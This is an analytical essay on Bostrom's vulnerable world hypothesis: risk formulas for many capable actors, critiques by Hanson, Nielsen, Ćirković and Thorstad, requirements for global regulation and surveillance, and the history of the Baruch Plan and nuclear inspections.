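In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many people each do something slightly damaging because they benefit from it, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone. For example, if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world could have faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% of each person's yearly income could tempt half the world's population to take an action that devastates civilization if that many people take it. Changing the minds of a few fanatics would not prevent this, because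 almost everyone has the motive.

The last category, Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"), covers pure accidents. It is named after the possibility that a physics experiment could unexpectedly convert the Earth into strangelets, which are hypothetical particles of strange matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations can be wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the error was in the yield calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

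He reserves Type-0 for cases in which the people responsible would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly believe that the benefits exceed the risks. If rivalry makes them hurry, the case belongs under Type-2a. Type-0 therefore fits awkwardly into an argument for regulation, because a world government relying on the same mistaken calculation would have approved the same test.

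### Many capable actors

The reasoning behind the Type-1 case has a simple mathematical form. Suppose N actors are each able to cause a catastrophe, each has a probability q of doing so in a given year, and they act independently. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)^N, so the annual risk is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

When this is small, it is roughly N times q. The table shows what happens if q is one in a million.

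| Capable actors | Annual risk | Chance of a century without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically nil |

If a million people had the means to end civilization, then for civilization to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, each person's chance of ending it in any given year could be no more than about one in ten trillion.

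These figures are correct only if the actors decide independently. If the same crisis or ideology would move many of them at once, their attempts would cluster in the same years, and the chance of at least one attempt in a given year would be lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either all of them act or none do, the annual risk is only q.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used the same formula to estimate how long a civilization with advanced biotechnology might last. Its chance of surviving y years is (1 − q)^(Ny), which gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(Nq) and a mean lifetime just under 1/(Nq). He assumes that N and q stay constant, that every actor has the same q, and that the first attempt always succeeds. q covers accidents and incompetence as well as malice. N includes only actors who can both obtain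 and deliver the weapon. For nuclear weapons, he sets N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

To guess how large N might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. These people might be able to use a civilization-ending technique if somebody discovered one. With 10,000 capable people and a q of one in ten million, civilization has a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a median lifetime of about 700 years. A million capable people with a q of one in a billion give the same median. If all 180,000 frequent authors had the means and q were one in ten million, the median would fall to 39 years.

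These medians also hold only if the number of capable people never grows. If that number grew by 2% a year, the 700-year median would fall to 135 years.

Sotos suggests that this could explain why astronomers see no other civilizations. After 80 times the median lifetime, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left, and the visible universe has about 10^24 stars. But the lack of sightings has many other possible explanations, such as intelligent life hardly ever arising, so it does little to confirm the model.

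The inputs are the weak point. Writing papers on genetics is very different from being able to end civilization, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms. He has no data for q, the yearly chance that a person with that ability uses it. He argues that his lifetimes are still a best case for any given average q, because variation around the average can only shorten them. That is true if the variation is between individuals. If one person in a group of a million were certain to attack this year and the rest never would, the average q would be one in a million and civilization would have no chance of surviving the year, but the formula gives it a 37% chance.

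But the opposite is true if the variation reflects our uncertainty about a q that everyone shares. With 10,000 capable people and a q known to be one in ten million, civilization has a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If q is instead equally likely to be one in a billion or 199 in a billion, its average is the same, but the chance rises to about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that people are much less dangerous than the average implies. Since nobody knows q, the model gives good reason to worry about widespread access to such weapons, but it cannot show that a civilization with them will be short-lived.

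### From devastation to existential catastrophe

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not by itself imply that a long future requires global regulation. That conclusion also requires that some future technologies would by default cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this stronger version the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, but sets it aside and uses a lower threshold of harm. Someone can consistently accept the ordinary version and reject the stronger one.

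In a model by J. Cooper, which Sotos describes, extinction comes long after devastation. The model starts with ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills, on average, half the population. That implies about a thousand releases in the first year, so devastation would be almost immediate. Yet extinction, which Cooper defined as a population below 4,000, took 8,000 years on average, presumably because each attack also reduces the number of possible attackers. Those 8,000 years would be wretched, and if civilization never recovered, they would count as an existential catastrophe even before extinction. The answer therefore depends in large part on whether a devastated world recovers, which Bostrom's threshold does not settle.

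A weaker premise might be enough, namely that most devastations are temporary but they keep happening and a few turn out to be permanent. If one devastation struck every century and one in a hundred was permanent, the existential risk would be 1% per century and humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, no more than about one in 95,000 could be permanent.

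This premise requires the danger to continue. The hypothesis doesn't guarantee that either, since a single black ball would make it true. Humanity might suffer one terrible disaster, find a defence and then be safe. Or the survivors might build the institutions their predecessors lacked. Bostrom expects strong public support for drastic measures once a few great cities are destroyed. In that case a long future would still depend on regulation, but the regulation could come after the disaster.

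Sotos argues that the danger could last because each new biological weapon may need its own defence. If biology allowed a million different attacks, and people needed a year to develop a defence against each, civilization could be exposed for a million years. He admits that this is speculative. It assumes that attackers keep finding new methods at least as fast as defenders find general defences.

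### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts the popular belief that small groups can do more and more damage. People say this about guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft and hacking, but he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

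This is a good reply to the claim that Type-1 dangers are already growing steadily. It is weaker for the other types, since the hydrogen bomb greatly increased what a state could destroy. A black ball might also arrive without a prior trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, called the atomic bomb a foolish project and predicted that it would never go off. A few decades earlier, almost nobody had suspected that such a weapon was possible.

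Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases. Some unlikely disasters would call for more governance and others for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them. He wants people to search as hard for unfamiliar dangers of strong governance as Bostrom does for unfamiliar benefits. This objection is a reason not to move quickly from the hypothesis to a policy, and Bostrom himself says his analysis cannot settle what to do.

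Humanity's record with inventions so far may be reassuring about the next invention, but it is less reassuring about the next thousand. Suppose people have made n major inventions without drawing a black ball, each draw is independent, and every possible proportion of black balls was equally likely before the first draw. The chance that the next m inventions include no black balls is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a thousand safe inventions, the next one is almost certainly safe, but the chance that the next thousand are all safe is only about a half, and for the next ten thousand it is 9%.

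The starting assumption treats black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, as fairly likely. A more optimistic assumption would lower the estimated risk. But the risk could also be higher than estimated, because later inventions may be more powerful than earlier ones. Survivors would also see no black balls in their past even if the risk were high, because a civilization that had drawn one might have nobody left to count it.

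A similar argument from nature is that if some easy process could destroy the world, it would probably have happened by chance during the Earth's long history. Nielsen partly accepts this, but chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the material can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and nobody would suspect the danger until they learned enough chemistry to start one. A single fire could then spread across the planet, fed by oxygen it released from the atmosphere. He has checked the chemistry only roughly, so the example is only a sketch of how a world could be vulnerable without anyone knowing it.

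Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that would make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He sees a range of positions between the two and complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly view as obvious. But he concedes that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and how they would interact. A cheap world-ending device would refute the friendly view too late to help, and even its use would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

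People therefore have to judge the hypothesis by how plausible it seems, and Nielsen thinks their judgements depend heavily on their training. Physicists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists have seen societies adapt. That is a reason for both groups to hold their views tentatively.

### Mapping technologies and shrinking the residual

The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that the danger deserves attention but thinks the urn makes technological change look too random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers could then identify the dangerous technologies, the urn's black balls, in advance and leave them undeveloped. He compares this to car repair, where a good mechanic doesn't need to know all of a car's tens of thousands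 of parts because he understands how the main groups of parts work together.

Ćirković answers the possible objection that the task is too complex by listing confident predictions that failed. Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say that the map is impossible. But these examples show only that experts often misjudge what technology can do, which is a reason to doubt a map that experts would have to draw. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the chain reaction after reading a report of that speech.

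The map could also be dangerous because it would show attackers where to look, which would raise Szilard's dilemma about secrecy again. Someone would still have to stop people from using what it showed. But even a partial map could help. Bostrom allows that the balls in a more realistic urn would have textures that hint at their colour, and he already advises researchers to avoid a few plainly dangerous lines of work.

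Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. If he is right, resisting totalitarianism would make the world safer, while heavy surveillance might create new enemies of civilization. But his main illustration is fictional, and he does not count how many real extremists have such a history. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by ecological ideas.

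Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. He assumes that a new weapon is about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could then span several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual helps only if that number is between half the residual's present size and its full present size, a span of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. That span is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

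The many-actor formula offers more support to Ćirković, who hopes mainly to buy time. When the annual risk is small, halving the number of dangerous people roughly halves it and doubles the expected wait for a catastrophe. But a very long future would need a much larger reduction. With 10,000 capable people and a q of one in ten million, the annual risk is 0.1%. If a deradicalization programme removed 99% of that risk, the remaining risk would be 0.1% per century, and humanity would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

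## How global regulation would contain a new threat

Even if most would-be attackers could be dissuaded, regulators would have to keep dangerous technology away from the few who remained or stop them before they used it. For example, a university laboratory might find a way to make a virus that could kill billions of people, and any trained biologist might be able to repeat the work with DNA from a commercial supplier. Someone would then have to notice the danger, judge how serious it was, agree on rules, restrict access, monitor laboratories, enforce the rules and revise them as the technology changed. A single state that did not take part could hinder every one of these steps.

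### From discovery to revision

The scientists who do the research and the bodies that fund and approve it are the most likely to notice the danger early. Bostrom suggests that funders and ethics committees consider whether a finding would reduce the skill a terrorist needs, as well as the usual risks to staff and patients. They would have to do this quietly. Scientists' debate over whether to publish some avian flu experiments may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. If one state doesn't screen research this way, its scientists may make the same discovery and put it online, and other governments will learn of it no sooner than anyone else.

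Somebody must then decide whether the danger outweighs the benefits, which might include a vaccine. If governments decide separately, at least one of them is likely to get it wrong. If 190 governments judge independently and each has a 1% chance of wrongly approving the work, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85%. Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. A joint decision would avoid it only if every state had to follow the result, and a mistaken joint decision would apply everywhere.

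When governments negotiate, they may have to choose between weak rules that all will sign and strict rules that some will refuse. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, cite Underdal's law, the observation that the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what a group does. A state that refuses strict rules can also tempt others to leave the agreement, because its companies will attract customers and researchers who find the rules a nuisance.

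Bostrom would restrict access by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. The companies would check their customers, and laboratories would run background checks on their staff. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but no worldwide system coordinates such rules, so bad actors can "shop around" for the most permissive country. Existing controls also focus on samples of germs, although information and equipment increasingly matter more, because somebody who can order a virus's DNA from an unregulated supplier abroad doesn't need to steal a sample.

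Inspectors would then have to track equipment and orders, visit laboratories and listen to whistleblowers. If a state kept them out, other governments could not tell whether its laboratories were making vaccines or weapons. Some might start their own secret weapons programmes as a precaution.

Regulators have to stop individuals before they act, because no punishment deters an attacker who is willing to die. Enforcing the rules against a state is harder. Bostrom imagines a government that refuses the safeguards because its constitution protects privacy. He thinks it would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed admirably in other ways. Other states could offer it help, cut off trade or, as a last resort, use force. But force could start the kind of war that regulators most want to prevent, especially if the state that refused had nuclear weapons.

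Finally, the rules would have to change with the technology. If cheap desktop machines could make long stretches of DNA, for example, monitoring a few suppliers would achieve little. The members might also want to relax the rules once a good vaccine existed. Each revision would give states a new chance to refuse, and an outsider could meanwhile develop the technique the members were trying to restrict.

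### The two governance gaps

Bostrom traces the world's vulnerability to a lack of reliable preventive policing within states and a lack of reliable cooperation between them. Containing the pathogen would require both, since police must stop the lone biologist and some global authority must deal with a state that will not police its own biologists.

Other threats need different remedies.

| Threat | Who would cause the damage | What would contain it |
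|---|---|---|
| A weapon that almost anyone can make | Individuals and small groups | Preventive policing everywhere, and global governance if any state refuses to provide it |
| A safe first strike | A few governments | Global governance |
| Much worse global warming | Most of the population | Global governance, with ordinary penalties for polluters |
| A new technique that lets criminal gangs grow without limit | Many people within a state | Much stronger policing |
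| An unforeseen accident | Scientists acting in good faith | More caution, and a way to hold back less careful rivals |

Better policing at home would not stop governments from attacking one another and might make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. A global authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and enforce the order with inspections as intrusive as necessary, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, which is true by definition, but the hard part is creating that governance.

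To limit global warming, by contrast, governments don't have to prevent every offence. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so governments can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment. They might not be able to tolerate even one offence involving a pathogen that could kill billions.

To show how far preventive policing could go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. If the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, or about 1.1 trillion dollars a year for eight billion people. The 140 dollars is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of what the system would cost today.

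Surveillance software might be unable to distinguish someone making a weapon from someone making a vaccine. If one person in a million intended an attack, the police would be looking for 8,000 people among eight billion. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would produce 800,000 false suspects, or a hundred for every would-be attacker. Bostrom expects that the public would probably support locking up innocent people at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities. Support would be much harder to find before such a disaster.

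### Weakest links, total effort and best efforts

Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good: no country can be excluded from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. How much damage one country can do by staying out depends on the kind of threat. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) distinguishes three kinds of global public goods: those that depend on a single best effort, those that depend on the states that contribute least, and those that depend on the combined efforts of all states.

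Polio eradication depends on the state that contributes least, because the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, every country therefore has a reason to help keep the others stable, since a failed state can spoil everyone's efforts. Controlling an easily made pathogen is similar. A rich country that has secured its own laboratories may gain more by paying for inspectors in a poor one than by tightening its rules at home.

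The total risk depends on every state, not just the weakest, because small risks add up. Suppose that each of 190 states has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophic release. The total annual risk is about 1.9%. If 189 of them eliminated their risk and one did nothing, the total would fall to one in 10,000, which is 190 times lower. That is still a thousand times higher than the annual risk of one in ten million that would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting a million years. The improvement would be smaller if attackers moved to the unregulated state. A treaty that nearly every state joins can therefore greatly reduce the risk and still leave far too much for a very long future.

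Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that the others could succeed without them. But many larger countries may also hope to leave the work to others. According to Anomaly, Barrett's remedy is to make staying outside a treaty expensive. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals did this by providing for trade sanctions against states that refused to comply once enough countries had signed. Such sanctions discourage free-riding and reassure each member that the others will do their part.

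One capable country could save everybody from a threat such as an approaching asteroid. It might benefit enough to justify paying for the whole project, but its leaders would still prefer another country to pay. Such a project can also create a new danger. *High risk, low reward* reports that leading writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose research into deflecting asteroids because somebody might use the technology to steer one towards Earth. Although one state could deflect an asteroid alone, every state with the technology would have to refrain from misusing it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* treats agreements of this kind separately, as "mutual restraint".

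### How reliable control must be

Suppose that the apocalyptic residual has 8,000 members, and that each of them can obtain the weapon and tries to use it once a century, which makes 80 attempts a year. If one success is enough to end civilization and the annual risk must stay at one in ten million, each attempt can have a chance of success of at most

1/10,000,000 ÷ 80 = 1.25 in a billion.

Three independent barriers that each stopped 999 attempts out of 1,000 would meet this standard, since 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a billion. But barriers rarely fail independently. A corrupt official might approve an illegal DNA order and also cancel the inspection that would have caught it.

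Rare failures of the whole system matter more than the performance of any one barrier. If the system broke down for one day each century, about 0.22 attempts would fall on that day on average. If one in ten unhindered attempts succeeded, that day would add a 2% risk per century, about 2,000 times the permitted level. A small gap in coverage would be worse. In a country with a thousandth of the world's population and no controls, eight members of the residual would make 0.08 attempts a year. At the same success rate, the annual risk would be 0.8%, or 80,000 times the permitted annual level.

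Regulators also could not confirm from experience that they had met the standard. After a century with 8,000 attempts and no successes, they could conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the chance of success per attempt was below about one in 2,700.

The standard becomes far easier to meet if few people can obtain the weapon. Suppose only 10,000 people have access to it and they are no more dangerous than anyone else. The expected number of them in the residual would be only 0.01, and the group would make an average of one attempt every 10,000 years. A one-in-a-thousand chance of success would then be low enough. Restricting access can achieve much more than watching everybody, but it requires a material, machine or skill that regulators can control, so it would not have worked for a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.

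The assumption about those 10,000 people is also optimistic. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory mailed the anthrax spores sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Vetting might keep such people out, but someone who wanted the weapon would have a reason to seek a job with access to it.

### Why waiting may be too late

Bostrom doubts that governments would have enough time to impose strict controls if they waited until they could see a definite threat. They would have to explain the danger, answer objections, negotiate and build the institutions. By the time one reluctant country joined, another might have changed its mind. A laboratory could publish a paper one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anybody might use it for mass destruction, leaving governments with days or even hours to act. If the details were too dangerous to publish, governments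 might also be unable to show the public why they needed new powers.

Suppose a treaty and its inspectorate take ten years to set up, and people can use the new weapon two years after the danger becomes clear. The world then has eight years without protection. At an annual risk of 10%, it has only a 43% chance of getting through them.

Bostrom suggests building the means of surveillance and interception in advance without fully using them. Several independent bodies might have to give permission before the system could run, and officials would see only the information they needed. He admits that even an idle system could make oppression more likely, but adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic.

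Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply a similar argument to artificial intelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor, evaluate and restrict dangerous AI work. People who disagree about whether to halt development could still support building this capacity. At present the most advanced systems require many thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could count. If developers came to need far fewer chips, this method would be much less effective.

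Preparing early works best when regulators know roughly what to prepare for. A register of AI chips, for example, would not stop an engineered virus. A general surveillance system would cover more threats, but it would invade privacy much more, and nobody could be sure it would work until an emergency came.

### Five conditions for governing a complex world

Fisher and Sandberg approach the problem from the study of complex systems, in which small changes can spread and grow with little warning. They argue that many proposals begin with a favourite form of government and then try to fit the world to it. They instead ask what the world requires, and arrive at five conditions that they consider necessary, though perhaps not sufficient:

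- **Recognition.** Governments must accept that they usually cannot achieve certainty or full control, and that their own actions affect the system they are trying to govern.
- **Flexibility and speed.** They must be able to change course quickly, perhaps by concentrating on a few decisions that make the most difference.
- **Integrated monitoring and action.** They must watch the right signs and act on them, as health workers do when they trace and isolate people exposed to a disease.
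- **Cooperation and coordination.** Individuals, groups and states must work together, because otherwise the system will seldom be fast or flexible.
- **Resilience and preparedness.** Societies must invest in advance in ways to survive a disaster that they fail to prevent, such as food production that does not need sunlight.

Bostrom's plan to prevent every attack does not require regulators to fully control a complex world, which the first condition rules out. They need to suppress only a few acts that nearly everybody opposes, and a narrow prohibition can work even when nobody can predict the wider economy. Enriching uranium, for instance, takes a large plant whatever else is happening in the world. The first condition is a better objection to a regulator that has to guess which of a thousand new discoveries will turn out to be dangerous.

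One drawback of flexibility, missing from the list, is that members who can easily revise a treaty can also easily weaken it when a threat seems remote. Fisher and Sandberg quote an ecologist who compares rigid corals, which resist strong currents, with kelp, which bends with them. A ban on an obviously catastrophic weapon may work better if it is hard to change, while rules for a rapidly developing technology need frequent revision.

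Monitoring can also distort what it measures. When officials turn an indicator into a target, people learn to improve the indicator without improving what it stands for. This is known as Goodhart's law. If governments judged inspectors by the number of laboratories they visited, the inspectors might make many short visits and find nothing.

Not every threat requires cooperation, since a single country could deflect an asteroid, but cooperation is much harder to do without when one careless state can endanger everybody. Resilience matters because no system of prevention is likely to meet the one in a billion standard. If civilization could recover from nine out of ten successful attacks, the acceptable chance of success for each attempt would be ten times higher, at about one in 80 million, though this is still a very demanding standard.

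Fisher and Sandberg compare 14 proposals against their five conditions and find that three meet them all. These three are mainly methods of planning and management, and one comes from supply chain research. They may help a willing government respond sensibly to surprises, but they would not give anyone the power to make an unwilling state comply. The scores are Fisher and Sandberg's own judgements and don't measure how well each method has prevented catastrophes, so the conditions are more useful for identifying a proposal's likely weaknesses than for guaranteeing its success.

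### Wisdom, unity and patience

Even if such a system could work, people would have to want to build and maintain it. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that this hope is "thin on details". Neither Sagan nor Ord explains very clearly what growing wiser means, why humanity should do so soon, or how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect less prejudice and more attention to global risks this century. Thorstad thinks that such familiar trends might help but could hardly reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. The seven steps of control supply some of the missing detail about what wiser people might do, but they don't explain why people would become wise enough to do it.

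Ord also hopes that humanity as a whole will have virtues such as unity. Thorstad replies that a government already cares about its own population. If a country with 5% of the world's people became part of a united humanity, the number of people whose safety counted would grow twentyfold. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far less than the time of perils hypothesis requires.

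The factor can exceed twenty. Thorstad writes that many nations have at least 5% of the world's population, but only India and China do. The factor is about 24 for the United States and more than a hundred for Britain. A more serious problem is that he compares how much governments care about the risk, when he should compare how far the risk would fall, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose ten equal countries each have a dangerous project worth 1 unit to its owner. Each project does 5 units of expected harm, spread evenly over the ten. A country acting alone compares its gain of 1 with its own share of the harm, 0.5, and goes ahead. All ten do the same, so each bears 5 units of expected harm for a gain of 1. A united government would compare the gain of 1 with the full harm of 5 and stop every project. It would give the harm only ten times as much weight as a single country does, but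 that would be enough to eliminate the risk from these projects.

Coordination can reduce risk even if nobody's concern for others changes. Imagine two rivals racing to build a dangerous machine, each of whom cares equally about everyone on Earth. If both took their time, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.1%. Each believes that if it alone slowed down, the other would rush to finish, with a 10% risk, but that if it kept racing, its own greater care would lower the risk to 8%. Both therefore race, for unselfish reasons. A verifiable agreement to slow down would cut the risk from 8% to 0.1%. Bostrom gives a similar example. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter, they would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would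 get the bomb first.

These examples resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Barrett (1999) writes that decentralization is "fatal to the collective good" if the players meet only once. Players who meet repeatedly can punish one another for cheating, so cooperation may survive without a central authority. States can punish one another during a long arms race, but not after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

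Barnett and Scher describe two ways artificial intelligence might develop if states failed to agree. The United States might race to build the most powerful systems and then control everyone else's. They rate this as carrying a high risk of war. Or countries might hold one another back by threatening sabotage, which would require security strong enough to keep the systems from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's work. The risk rating is their own judgement, but the two scenarios show why governments may increase a danger even when they fully understand it.

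Thorstad grants part of this in the same paper's discussion of economic growth, where he says that safety is a global public good, that theory predicts nations will provide too little of it, and that each nation would prefer to leave the work to others. His argument about unity omits the benefit of solving this problem, so it understates what coordination could achieve.

His conclusion may still be right. If 90% of existential risk came from races and free-riding, and unity removed both, the risk would fall only tenfold, from one in six per century to one in sixty, not to one in 95,000. Lone attackers and honest mistakes would still be dangerous, so a united world would also need strong preventive policing and good judgement about new technologies.

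Public impatience is another difficulty. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments think further ahead, but Thorstad doubts that largely impatient people would make great sacrifices for the distant future. He thinks they might well reject a government much more patient than the average voter.

If the risk were high, even voters who cared only about themselves and their children would have good reason to pay for protection. If Ord's estimate of one in six this century were correct and every existential catastrophe killed everyone, the risk would amount to about 15 million expected deaths a year among people now alive. At a risk of one in a thousand per century, the figure would be about 80,000 a year. At one in ten million per year, it would be 800, far fewer than die on the roads. People alive now would therefore benefit least from the last reductions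 in risk, which matter most for a long future, even though they would have to pay for them.

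## How well global regulation has worked so far

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies by international agreement since 1945. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the Soviet Union helped write the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly broke it on an enormous scale. Nearly all of this experience concerns states, so it is most informative about rivalry between governments. No agreement has yet had to stop individuals from using a weapon that almost anyone could make.

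### The 1946 plans for the atomic bomb

The first attempt was also the most ambitious. In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, set out a plan for controlling nuclear technology in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants thought that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that a United Nations agency own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, under licence and inspection. The agency would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage.

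Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto Security Council action on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Within days the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

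In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

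Even sincere negotiators would have struggled to agree on the order of the steps, because when only one side has the weapon, it is very hard to find an order that keeps both sides equally safe at every stage. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would reveal their uranium deposits and laboratories first, and the Americans could then withdraw having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining strengths were secrecy about their research and secrecy about their uranium, and that his government wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the Americans would disarm before anyone knew what the Soviets were building.

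Inspection raised a deeper difficulty, because inspectors free to search the Soviet Union for a secret bomb would also have learned where American bombers should strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their survival. The same problem can arise whenever inspectors have to examine what keeps a state safe.

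The argument over the veto mattered less than Baruch believed. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval. Some Americans were ready to do so. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted Baruch's plan.

This is a single case from an unusual time, just after a terrible war, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome. It gives Bess some encouragement, because within a year of Hiroshima the world's strongest state officially proposed handing its most powerful weapon to an international body. But the Americans never faced a serious test of whether they would go through with it.

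### Checking for secret bombs

The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body, began to apply "partial measures" in 1957, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The agency's inspectors check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had already tested nuclear weapons, could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and review camera footage. They aim to notice in time if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

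In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Besides the original five, these are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which built its weapons after announcing that it had left. South Africa dismantled its six finished bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its records and uranium stocks.

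Inspectors have also missed a great deal. Iraq belonged to the treaty throughout the 1980s and worked secretly on a bomb, partly at a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. In practice they checked only what Iraq declared, and they discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which allows inspectors to visit undeclared places and take samples, but each state may choose whether to accept it.

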